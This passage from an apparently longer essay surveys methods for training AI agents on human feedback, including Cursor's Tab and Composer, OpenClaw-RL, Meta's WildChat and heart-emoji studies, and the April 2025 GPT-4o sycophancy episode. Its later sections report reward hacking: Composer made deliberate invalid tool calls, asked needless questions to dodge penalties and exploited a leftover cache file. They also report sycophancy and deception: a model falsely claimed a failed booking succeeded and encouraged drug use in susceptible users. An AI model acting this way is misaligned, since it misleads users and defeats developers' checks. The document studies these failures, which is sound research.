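where *h* is the hint. The new model sees only the state *s*, but should give each action the probability that the old model gave it after reading the hint. This technique is called context distillation. It provides more information than one corrected answer would, because the model learns from the probabilities of all the possible next tokens. OpenClaw-RL extracts similar hints from users' replies.

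Alakuijala and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B on two sets of tasks, ToolQA (looking up information in databases and documents) and OfficeBench (email, calendars, spreadsheets and similar work).

| Agent | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with all hints in its prompt | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| After round 1 (initial hints) | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| After round 2 (corrective hints) | 95.7% | 87.3% |
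| After round 3 (corrective hints) | 97.9% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o with all hints in its prompt | 92.8% | 89.9% |

The corrective rounds needed only 36 hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench. So few hints can be enough only when mistakes recur in a recognisable form. ToolQA's test questions also followed the same templates as its training questions. When the researchers held some templates out of training, the final agent scored 86.4% on them, slightly below GPT-4o's 87.1%.

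Both methods use human intervention to produce an agent that needs less of it. Neither experiment tested whether the trained agent worked better with a person, for example by taking corrections more readily or giving clearer updates. Training on Apollo's runs may well teach some of this, since they contain real advice followed by actions that fit it. But the published results show only that people's comments can improve an agent that works alone.

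### Correcting a model's own mistakes

Alakuijala and colleagues corrected mistakes made by the model they were training, whereas Apollo's annotators corrected Claude's mistakes, which may differ from GLM-4.5's. Research on imitation learning, in which a model learns by copying an expert, explains why this difference could matter.

A perfect demonstration shows which file to open first, but not what to do after twenty turns in the wrong file. A model that has seen only perfect runs has no examples to follow once it makes a mistake, so it is likely to make more. Researchers use the term "covariate shift" for this mismatch between the situations a model sees in training and those it encounters in use.

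Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how quickly errors can accumulate. Suppose a model copies an expert and chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the expert visits. Over *T* steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, its extra cost can reach

$$T^2\varepsilon$$

There are *T* chances to make the first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to *T* later steps. Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act and asks the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached. The learner trains on all the answers collected so far, then acts again. With enough rounds, the extra cost is at most

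$$u\,T\varepsilon + \text{a constant}$$

Here ε is the error rate in situations the learner reaches, and *u* is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a 50-step task with ε at 1% and *u* at 1, the first bound gives 25 and the second gives 0.5 plus the constant. These are worst cases, and the two error rates may differ, since the learner's situations can be harder than the expert's. If a mistake can't be repaired, as when an agent deletes the only copy of some data, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears.

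*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to coding agents. The student model starts a task, and at a random point within the first 30 turns a stronger model takes over and finishes it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert found and fixed it. The researchers keep only the runs that pass the tests, and mask all the student's turns. Because the expert finishes the run instead of supplying one action at a time, as in DAgger, the tests can check whether its corrections worked.

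Their 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified before this training. Training on 3,000 full runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised that to 36.0%. Training instead on a mixture of 2,000 full runs and 961 corrected ones raised it to 40.0%, which is 20 more of the 500 issues than with full runs alone. When the researchers left the student's turns unmasked, nearly all the benefit vanished, and the score was only 31.8%. Masking made no difference for a smaller student. Unlike in Apollo, masking here removes everything the weaker model did, including its sensible actions.

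*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original method. Either the student or the teacher acts on each turn, and the teacher takes fewer turns as training goes on. The teacher also supplies its preferred action for every turn, including those the student takes. On SWE-bench Verified, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 27.3% and 29.8%, 3.9 and 3.6 points above the strongest rival method.

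No person gave corrections in either study. Lauffer and colleagues mention human experts only as a possible extension. People do give corrections in robotics, which Lambert used as a comparison for very long tasks. In *ALOE* (2026), a person watches a robot and takes control if it is about to drop or damage a phone. If the robot fails or runs out of time, the person restores the scene to the point of failure and demonstrates how to finish from there. The person intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) describes a similar cycle, with software that removes the awkward transitions where a person takes over from the robot.

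### The cost of skilled attention

DAgger would require a huge amount of work from human experts, because they would have to choose an action for every step of every run. Apollo and *Memento No More* require much less human work, but they still need a lot of skilled attention.

Fu and colleagues don't report how many hours their annotators spent. As a rough illustration, suppose an annotator checks a 30-hour run every ten minutes during 4 hours of script-writing and every six hours during 26 hours of training. At five minutes each, the 28 or so checks would take a little over two hours. That is far less than watching the whole run, but still too much for the hundreds of thousands of runs in the AppWorld experiment. Computing adds to the expense, since half of Apollo's training tasks allowed up to 48 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

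Some of the feedback can be automated. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) generates feedback automatically after a run and trains on it only at selected turns. On AppWorld and a set of tool-use tasks, this scored up to 13.6 points higher on average than feedback on every turn, and each training step took less than half the time. If that holds for human feedback, a few well-placed comments may help more than a label on every step.

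Choosing those comments takes expertise. *Memento No More* used its own authors as annotators. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce language-model research, recruited 30 specialists who each had to meet at least two of three conditions, such as having a PhD or several relevant publications, or having two recent first-author papers at leading venues. They took about five hours to annotate a paper, but only about ten minutes to evaluate a piece of code.

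Someone without that background can notice that a job has stalled or a processor is idle, but may not know whether a proposed loss function is sensible. Bad advice could do particular harm in Apollo because the filter removes earlier actions that conflict with it, so a mistaken annotator could remove a sound decision from the training data and leave a worse one.

In the benchmark tasks, a score or a known answer can show that the advice didn't help. A week-long laboratory experiment may have no such check until it ends, and it might be hard to find someone who could reliably judge it halfway through. Fu and colleagues expect human guidance to remain useful until AI systems are better than the best human professionals at finding problems and giving advice.

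## Cursor's training on the reactions of its users

Apollo's annotators watched an agent to produce training data. Cursor gets similar data from ordinary use of its code editor, as people accept, undo and complain about the model's work. Cursor is the best-documented commercial case of training on users' reactions, though nearly all the figures come from the company itself. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product's new name is Grok Build.

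### Tab and the cost of a rejected suggestion

Cursor began with Tab, a small, fast model that predicts the user's next edit. Tab can show a suggestion whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and the user presses the Tab key to accept it. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody can know what the user will type next, so a good model has to show nothing part of the time. In 2022, GitHub's rival product Copilot filtered its suggestions with a separate, simple statistical model, which took 11 inputs and hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor instead wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions.

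Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. The expected reward is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A developer who preferred a threshold of 40% could use rewards of 0.6 for acceptance and −0.4 for rejection. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

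The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. For example, if they used to accept 25 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 25 out of 79, and the number they ignored would fall from 75 to 54.

Tab is an easy case for this kind of training. Users accept or reject each suggestion within seconds, so it is usually clear which step the feedback applies to. Inattention also does less harm than it did with Claude Code's permission requests, where tired testers approved dangerous commands. A Tab user who isn't paying attention keeps typing, which counts as a rejection.

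The rejections are less informative. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of the system, which records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who accepts a long suggestion after reading it for 11 seconds would be recorded as rejecting it.

### Why old reactions lose their value

Tab learns through the policy gradient, the update rule that trains most agents. The rule averages over the actions of the current model. After one update, the logged reactions are to the previous version's actions, so the developer needs new ones.

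Cursor has to release a new model to users and wait for their reactions, whereas a developer with a simulator can run the new model immediately. In September 2025, releasing a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Suppose users complain about long explanations, and an update makes the explanations shorter. If the developer keeps training on the same complaints, the explanations keep getting shorter, even after users would find them too short. The developer can tell that the change has gone far enough only from users' reactions to the new model.

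A developer can partly correct for this by giving more weight to old responses that the new model is more likely to produce than the old one was. But the weights get too large for long responses. If the new model makes each of 200 tokens just 2% more likely, the response gets 52 times its normal weight, and a few such responses can dominate the update. Fresh responses matter even in simulation, as the AppWorld experiment showed when it made two updates from each batch instead of one.

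### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer, Cursor's model for agent work, is trained mainly in a conventional way. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model attempts coding tasks in simulated copies of the Cursor environment, and the final reward applies to every token it produced during the attempt, including the summaries it writes when it runs out of room for the full record. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

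*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a further stage of training that uses real sessions. Cursor releases a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with it. Software converts their reactions into rewards, and training uses these to adjust the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version, including on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so all or almost all of the data comes from the version being trained.

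Cursor trains on its users' reactions for a reason close to the argument from use. Composer's environment consists of a computer and a person who directs and oversees the model, and Jackson and colleagues find it "much easier to simulate the computer than the person". They object that having a language model play the user introduces its own errors. Training on real users removes the need to simulate them.

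Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks that earn more reward there.

Real sessions have a serious disadvantage, however, because each request gets only one attempt. In simulation, a developer might run 16 or 128 attempts at the same task and compare them, as GRPO does. When a real user complains, the log contains no other attempt to compare, which would help show whether the response was poor or the request was hard. Jackson and colleagues call the objective noisy and say that seeing progress requires large batches.

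Failures also do more harm when they affect a real user. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that a model must already be good before this stage can begin, because people won't use a bad one, and so won't react to it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks AI supplied part of the infrastructure, called training on users the "cherry on top". The description is fair, since simulated tasks taught Composer to reason and use its tools, with a reward for the whole run, and users' reactions then refined the result.

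### What the A/B test measured

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The test ran in Auto, the setting where Cursor chooses the model for the user.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (how long the user waits) | −10.3% |

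All three changes are improvements, but the first two are small. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or say whether the percentages are relative. If the percentages are relative, and dissatisfied follow-ups were as common as pushback in SWE-chat, the rate would have fallen from 46% of prompts to about 44.6%. With Cursor's traffic, even a change that small could be statistically significant, but the post reports no sample sizes or margins of error.

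The gains are also hard to interpret. A faster agent may irritate people less even if its code is no better, so shorter waits could explain part of the drop in complaints. An edit can stay in the code because it is right or because nobody has found the bug yet, and users who have given up don't send follow-ups. If the reward included these same measures, as seems likely, the test shows that training improved the measures it targeted. That would still be an achievement on live traffic, but an improvement on a measure left out of the reward would be stronger evidence. Cassano declined to discuss the reward in his interview.

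Cursor also didn't compare the method with using the same computing power for more simulated training. So the test supports the claim that users' reactions can improve an agent that is already good, but it can't show that developers need those reactions.

### Two ways to escape a bad reward

Tab's reward is 0 when it shows no suggestion, which teaches the model to hold back when a suggestion would probably fail, as Cursor intended. Composer's training unintentionally left the model two similar ways to avoid a penalty.

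In one case, Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning one that didn't follow the required format. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples never received a negative reward.

Broken calls can become more likely even if nothing rewards them. Suppose that a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the agent fails a certain kind of task four times in five. A proper attempt earns −0.6 on average, so training makes proper attempts less likely. The probability they lose shifts to broken calls, the only kind of output that training never penalizes. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

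The other way Composer learned to avoid a low reward was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits it made, and asking a question instead let it avoid writing code that users might dislike. Without a fix, Composer would have edited far less often. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate was stable, but it hasn't published the new rule.

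An invented example shows what such a rule has to get right. Suppose that an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of surviving is worth −0.2, so asking a question looks better, however clear the request was. Now let the reward include whatever happens after the user answers, and charge 0.2 for the interruption:

| What the answer does to the chance of keeping the edit | Edit at once | Ask, then edit |
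|---|---|---|
| Raises it from 40% to 45% | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Raises it from 40% to 90% | −0.2 | +0.6 |

With these numbers, the agent should ask only in the second case, where the answer is useful. A reward computed only up to the question, or only from edits, is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires following the session past the question.

This failure bears directly on Lambert's argument, because asking at the right moment is one of the main skills an agent needs if people are to work with it through intermediate steps. Real requests often call for clarifying questions. The median task description in CursorBench has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that Cursor examined. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a prompt is ambiguous, but their reward taught it to ask when an edit was risky. A simple count of clarifying questions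 would have made the agent appear to be getting more cooperative.

Even if premise 3 is correct and outcome rewards fail to teach good behaviour at intermediate points, rewards from users' sessions can teach bad behaviour at those points. The effect depends largely on which reactions the developer records and how it handles cases with no reaction to record. A reward based on approval may also encourage flattery.

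Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every stage of the data collection can contain a loophole. They argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get something done and won't tolerate it. "If our reward truly captures what users want", they write, a higher reward means a better model. But in both of their examples the reward had failed to do this, and Cursor discovered the excess questions through its own monitoring rather than through widespread complaints. Users' reactions help to expose a loophole only if someone also checks measures outside the reward.

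### Hints at chosen points in a run

Sequoia Capital interviewed Cassano after the release of Composer 2 and raised Karpathy's complaint that a long run yields only one number. Cassano declined to say how Cursor dealt with this. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes one answer, which is to give the model feedback in words at the point where it went wrong.

In Cursor's example, the agent tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, receives the error "Tool not found", and continues. This one mistake among hundreds of valid calls barely affects the final reward.

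To correct it, Cursor goes back to that turn and inserts a short hint into the model's context, such as a reminder that lists the available tools. With the hint in view, the model gives a lower probability to the missing tool and a higher one to a valid replacement. Cursor then uses context distillation, as *Memento No More* did, with the hinted model as the teacher and the model without the hint as the student. Cursor applies it only to selected turns, during reinforcement learning. In outline, the training minimises

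$$L = L_{\text{run}} + \lambda \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{turn}} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t),\; \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid s_t, h)\big)$$

Here *h* is the hint, *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets the weight of the correction. The sum covers only the tokens of the faulty turn. Cursor keeps the usual objective for the whole run as the first term.

For example, the student might call the missing tool with probability 0.6 and a valid one with probability 0.3, and the hint might change these to 0.01 and 0.9. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards 0.01 and 0.9 when it doesn't see the hint.

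Cursor's hints are step-level feedback in a commercial agent. They are more informative than the −1 a process reward model would give, because they show the model what to do instead. Cursor constructs them during training rather than taking them from users' reactions, and says their purpose is to assign credit over runs of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Composer 2.5 is therefore evidence for the technical argument that long runs need finer feedback. Cursor also applied hints to the model's communication style, and it names confusing explanations among the faults that a final reward handles badly. Premise 3 concerns faults of that kind, so Composer 2.5 also gives some indirect support to the argument from use.

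It is unclear how much the hints contributed, because Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor and published no version of the model without the hints. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports independent results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose index of coding agents put Composer 2.5 third with 63 points, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65. The index measures how well an agent handles coding tasks and questions about code, so it is weak evidence of whether people find the agent easier to work with. Cursor runs some more relevant tests. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists evaluations of how the model handles ambiguous prompts, questions that call for no edits, and interruptions or feedback in the middle of a run, but its main results cover only accuracy and cost.

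The additional synthetic tasks also had loopholes. In some of them, Cursor removed a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. On one such task, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. Cheating is thus a problem both in simulation, where the loopholes lay in files that the task's designers had overlooked, and in live training, where they lay in how Cursor turned sessions into rewards.

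### Rarer verdicts on longer work

When Cursor described its five-hour loop, most sessions were short, and users reacted to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to spend longer working in the background and to come back to the user every few hours or less often. They expect this to make feedback rarer but "crisper", because the user will judge a complete outcome rather than a single edit.

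Cursor has done more than any other company to document learning from people at intermediate points, but it expects to have fewer such points to learn from. If it is right, training on users' reactions will turn into outcome training, with the same problem of assigning credit to individual steps. Premise 1 would then hold for how people work with agents today but become less true as agents improve.

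Longer tasks would also make it harder to train on users' reactions, because the reactions would arrive later. If Cursor released a new version every five hours and a user judged one after a week, about 33 newer versions would have appeared by then, and the judgment would apply to a model that Cursor was no longer training. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor is currently trying to shorten the interval between updates but will have to lengthen it again as tasks get longer.

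The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that developers can now run fleets of agents in parallel. In one experiment, some agents planned and others carried out the plans, and together they rebuilt the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Agents had learned to leave core code alone when working with people on existing projects. This habit suits supervised work but hindered the agents when they worked on their own, so Cursor had to deliberately let them break things. Training for intermediate use may therefore make a model less effective when it has to work unattended.

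Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Karpathy in 2025, extends this idea in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). He imagines an AI system at the end of 2027 that works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the base model would absorb what the system had learned that week, perhaps by the method Cursor uses for its hints. The teacher would be the model with the week's experience in its context, and the student would be the model without it.

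One binary verdict on a week's work is about as far from step-level supervision as human feedback can get. But the verdict only decides whether the week is worth learning from. The training signal comes from comparing teacher and student token by token, which needs no further scores from anyone. And because the person and the system work together, the context could contain dozens of corrections, preferences and answered questions, all of which could affect what the model learns. Patel's forecast therefore counts against the need for people to score intermediate steps, but much less against the value of what they say while they work.

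The weekly verdict would also judge good and bad work together. A good week can include bad habits, which the model might learn. As Patel describes it, the model learns only from a thumbs up, so it could learn nothing from five sound days followed by one disastrous mistake.

Patel doubts that current methods could learn much from one person's week. His example of what works now is Tab, a model that learns the same objective from more than 400 million requests a day. He thinks a single session is far too little for today's training methods, though it may contain enough for a human colleague to learn from. Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful, and are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. They have reported no results, and their existing loop needs billions of tokens for each update. An organisation with a few hundred programmers would take much longer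 than five hours to produce that many, and the reactions would grow older before its agent could learn from them.

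## OpenClaw-RL and learning from what a user says next

Cursor needs billions of tokens from its users for each update. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, March 2026, later revised) reports that an agent adapted to one user after a few dozen exchanges, although a language model played the user. The agent runs in OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant for people's own computers. According to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*, the researchers, from Princeton University, have no direct connection with the OpenClaw team.

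An agent always receives something after it acts, such as a reply, a tool's output, a test result or a changed screen. Most training systems use this only as context for the next action. Wang and colleagues also treat it as feedback on the action before it. If they are right, people who correct an agent's partial work are already providing step-level feedback, and developers only have to extract it.

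The feedback comes in two kinds. Evaluative feedback indicates how well the action went. A user who asks the same question again was probably dissatisfied, and a passing test suggests that an edit worked. Directive feedback also indicates what to do instead, as in "you should have checked the file first". A score of −1 would record the complaint but not the advice, so OpenClaw-RL uses a separate training method for each kind.

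### Scoring an action by what follows it

OpenClaw-RL calls its method for evaluative feedback "binary RL", although it has three scores. A judge model reads the agent's output and whatever came next, then rates the action 1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for unclear. The software can run the judge several times and take the majority score, which removes some random errors but not a mistake the judge makes every time.

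The score becomes the advantage for every token in the action. As in Cursor's live training, the model attempts each request only once, so an answer to an easy request gets the full score of 1 even if almost any answer would have satisfied the user.

The revised paper includes the judge's instructions. Under these instructions, the judge should rate a tool call as good if it returns a result without an error, and an output as bad if the user asks for a change.

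Suppose the agent edits the wrong file and reports that it has finished, and the user replies, "Wrong file." The edit earns 1 because the tool worked. The final message earns −1 because the user's reply is applied to the last step of the turn, whether or not that step was at fault. Training would then encourage the wrong edit and discourage the final message.

The rule about changes also penalises good work when users simply change their minds.

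### Learning from a hint in the reply

For directive feedback, Wang and colleagues use context distillation, as *Memento No More* and Cursor did, but they take the hint from the user's reply. The procedure has four steps:

1. The judge decides whether the reply contains something that would have improved the agent's response. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences. Wang and colleagues don't use the reply itself because it may also contain an unrelated question.
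2. The judge does this several times, and the software keeps the longest hint. If there is no usable hint, it drops the example.
3. The software adds the hint to the user's original message.
4. The model reads the extended message and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its original response. It doesn't write a new response.

The advantage of token *i* is the difference that the hint makes:

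$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid s, h, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid s, y_{<i})$$

Here *y* with subscript *i* is the token, *y* with subscript *<i* stands for the tokens before it, *s* is the conversation, and *h* is the hint.

For example, a user asks how to fix a settings file, and the agent answers "Delete line 12 of config" without opening it. The user replies, "You should have checked the file first", and the judge writes the hint "Read the file before suggesting a change." With invented probabilities, three of the tokens might score as follows:

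| Token | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
| line | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| config | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |

Training makes "Delete" much less likely as an opening and leaves the probability of "line" unchanged. Binary RL would give all three tokens an advantage of −1. Wang and colleagues also combine the methods by adding the two advantages, which gives −2.79, −1 and −0.82.

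The March version scores only tokens that the agent wrote, so it can make "Delete" less likely but doesn't directly make a better opening, such as "First", more likely. The revised version compares the model's four most likely tokens at each position, so it can raise the probability of "First" if that is among them. It also limits how much any one difference can change the model. In one experiment without this limit, responses kept getting longer until half of them were cut off, compared with a fifth with it.

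### Tests with a simulated student and teacher

The experiments used a language model in place of real users. It played a student who used OpenClaw for school maths homework and didn't want the answers to look AI-written. It also played a teacher who wanted specific, friendly comments on that homework. The agent was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the system updated it after every 16 training samples.

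The model that played the user also scored how well the agent's first answer to each problem suited that user. For the student, the score averaged 0.17 over 36 problems before training.

| Training method | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Binary RL | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hints | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Hints took longer to work because few replies contained a usable one. Binary RL barely helped by itself, but combining it with hints produced the improvement much sooner. Wang and colleagues describe a clearly visible change after 36 exchanges with the student and 24 with the teacher. The Decoder reports that the teacher's score rose from 0.22 to 0.90.

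This was an easy kind of personalisation. The student wanted the same thing in every session, and the model that expressed the preference also judged the result. One sentence in the agent's prompt might have worked as well, but the March experiments didn't test this. The scores measured how well the responses matched the user's preferences, not whether the mathematics was right.

The teacher's case shows how the agent can overdo friendliness. Before training, one comment read "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, the agent wrote several paragraphs of praise that included emoji and the phrase "Brilliant work!" The simulated teacher had asked for friendliness, so the training succeeded by that measure. The experiment can't show whether a pupil would learn more from the new comment.

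### Step scores on longer tasks

Wang and colleagues also trained agents to use a terminal, operate programs on a screen, repair software and call tools. These tasks have no user, so the judge rates each step from the tool's output or the new screen. The reward for a step is

$$r_t = o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j$$

where *o* is the outcome of the whole run and each *v* is one of the judge's *m* votes. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, a good step in a failed run can earn 1, while a bad step in a successful run can earn 0. The algorithm then compares steps with the same number in different runs. This is simpler than MileGPO's search for matching situations, but two agents may be doing quite different things by their fifth step.

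Adding step scores to outcome rewards raised accuracy from 17% to 30% for the tool-calling agent and from 31% to 33% for the screen agent. Wang and colleagues tested the screen agent on tasks from its training set. During training, the terminal agent improved from about 17% to just under 50%, and the coding agent from 5% to 18%. However, the researchers don't report a comparison between outcome rewards and combined rewards for these two agents, so it's unclear how much step scores contributed to their gains.

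OpenClaw-RL's claim that step rewards are "vital for long-horizon tasks" goes beyond its evidence. The large gain was in tool calling, which was tested on competition mathematics and which the paper classes as a medium-length task. On the screen tasks, which it classes as long, the gain was two points.

### Meta's work on real conversations

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, worked with messages from real people. Their source was WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had GPT-4o sort the users' messages by type. Leaving out the first message of each conversation, the shares work out as follows:

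| What the user did next | Share of follow-up messages |
|---|---|
| Made a new request | 55% |
| Tried again and gave feedback | 36% |
| Tried again without feedback | 7% |
| Expressed praise or satisfaction | 2% |

More than a third of follow-ups contain feedback a model could learn from, which supports the idea behind OpenClaw-RL. But over half are new requests, which are hard to interpret. OpenClaw-RL's judge counts a user moving on as a good sign and an unrelated follow-up as unclear, but a user who has given up on a question may also move on or ask about something unrelated.

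Jin and colleagues turned the messages into training data in two ways. When a user asked for a change, the model rewrote its response using the comment, and training favoured the rewrite over the original. For each other request, the model wrote 64 responses, and a reward model ranked them using a summary of what that user had liked in earlier conversations. Training then favoured the highest-ranked response over the lowest-ranked.

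To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B, the model they were training, write new responses to replace ChatGPT's. The feedback came from real users, but they were reacting to ChatGPT's original answers, so a complaint that an answer was too brief might follow a long one from Llama. The training also used a fixed collection of conversations, so no user ever responded to the improved model.

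To test the results, another OpenAI model, o3, compared the trained models' answers with ChatGPT's originals on conversations from 100 users.

| Training | Judge preferred the model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's comment | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's comment | 52.0% |
| Reward model without the user's history | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the user's history | 51.3% |

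Training on guided rewrites raised the rate by 19.5 points. Of these, 13.8 came from practising on the same requests without seeing any comment, and users' comments added the other 5.7. In a smaller test, ten people preferred answers from the trained models to those from the untrained model 73% to 74% of the time. These people hadn't written the messages, so they had to guess what the users wanted.

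The method also depended heavily on filtering. A reward model discarded rewrites that it rated below the original, and a further filter removed low-quality examples. The guided rewrites improved the result by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 without it.

Jin and colleagues had no real conversations about mathematics, so they simulated some from the step labels in OpenAI's PRM800K. The simulated user pointed to a faulty line with a remark like "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and the model tried again. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Lightman and colleagues had used these labels to train a scorer, and here they also worked as conversational feedback, though Jin and colleagues report no result for rewriting the same solutions without the remark.

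### When approval becomes the reward

A correction such as "wrong file" is fairly direct evidence of a mistake. Approval is less reliable, because a user can be pleased with a bad answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another team at Meta (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained on the heart emoji that live users attach to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. The team trained a model to predict hearts and used its score as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

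In a live test, the version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Training too hard for hearts also produced repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often give a heart at the end of a warm conversation. The predictor also tended to score justified refusals lower, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal.

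OpenAI had a more serious form of the problem in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

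The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the harm came from the ratings.

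OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the users' response.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced worse behaviour in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B, a small model, on approval from simulated users. In one task, the user wanted to book a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

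In another task, which resembled therapy, some simulated users approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users responded this way, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. This would hardly show up in an average satisfaction score, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it.

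Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad answers. Their study therefore shows that a model can learn during training to find and exploit such users, but it doesn't show how common they are among real people.

OpenClaw-RL's judge would probably miss the booking lie too. It would give the failed tool call −1, but when it rates the next message, "Your ticket is booked", it sees only that message and the user's reply. If the reply is "Great, thanks!", the lie gets a score of 1.

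Hints give some protection against this, since a thank-you contains nothing to correct. But if a user who is wrong writes "No, I'm right, you should have agreed with me", the judge may turn that into a hint, and the model would learn to agree with the user.

### Defences against bad feedback

A developer can combine users' reactions with other rewards, as Han and colleagues did. With a third of the weight on hearts, their model lost less helpfulness and still received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline. GPT-4o's main reward was supposed to provide this kind of balance, so the protection depends on getting the weights right.

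Filters can remove harmful examples before training, but the model may still learn harmful behaviour that they miss. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini screen the booking conversations, the model stopped falsely claiming success but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The researchers also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although they improved the model's scores on safety tests.

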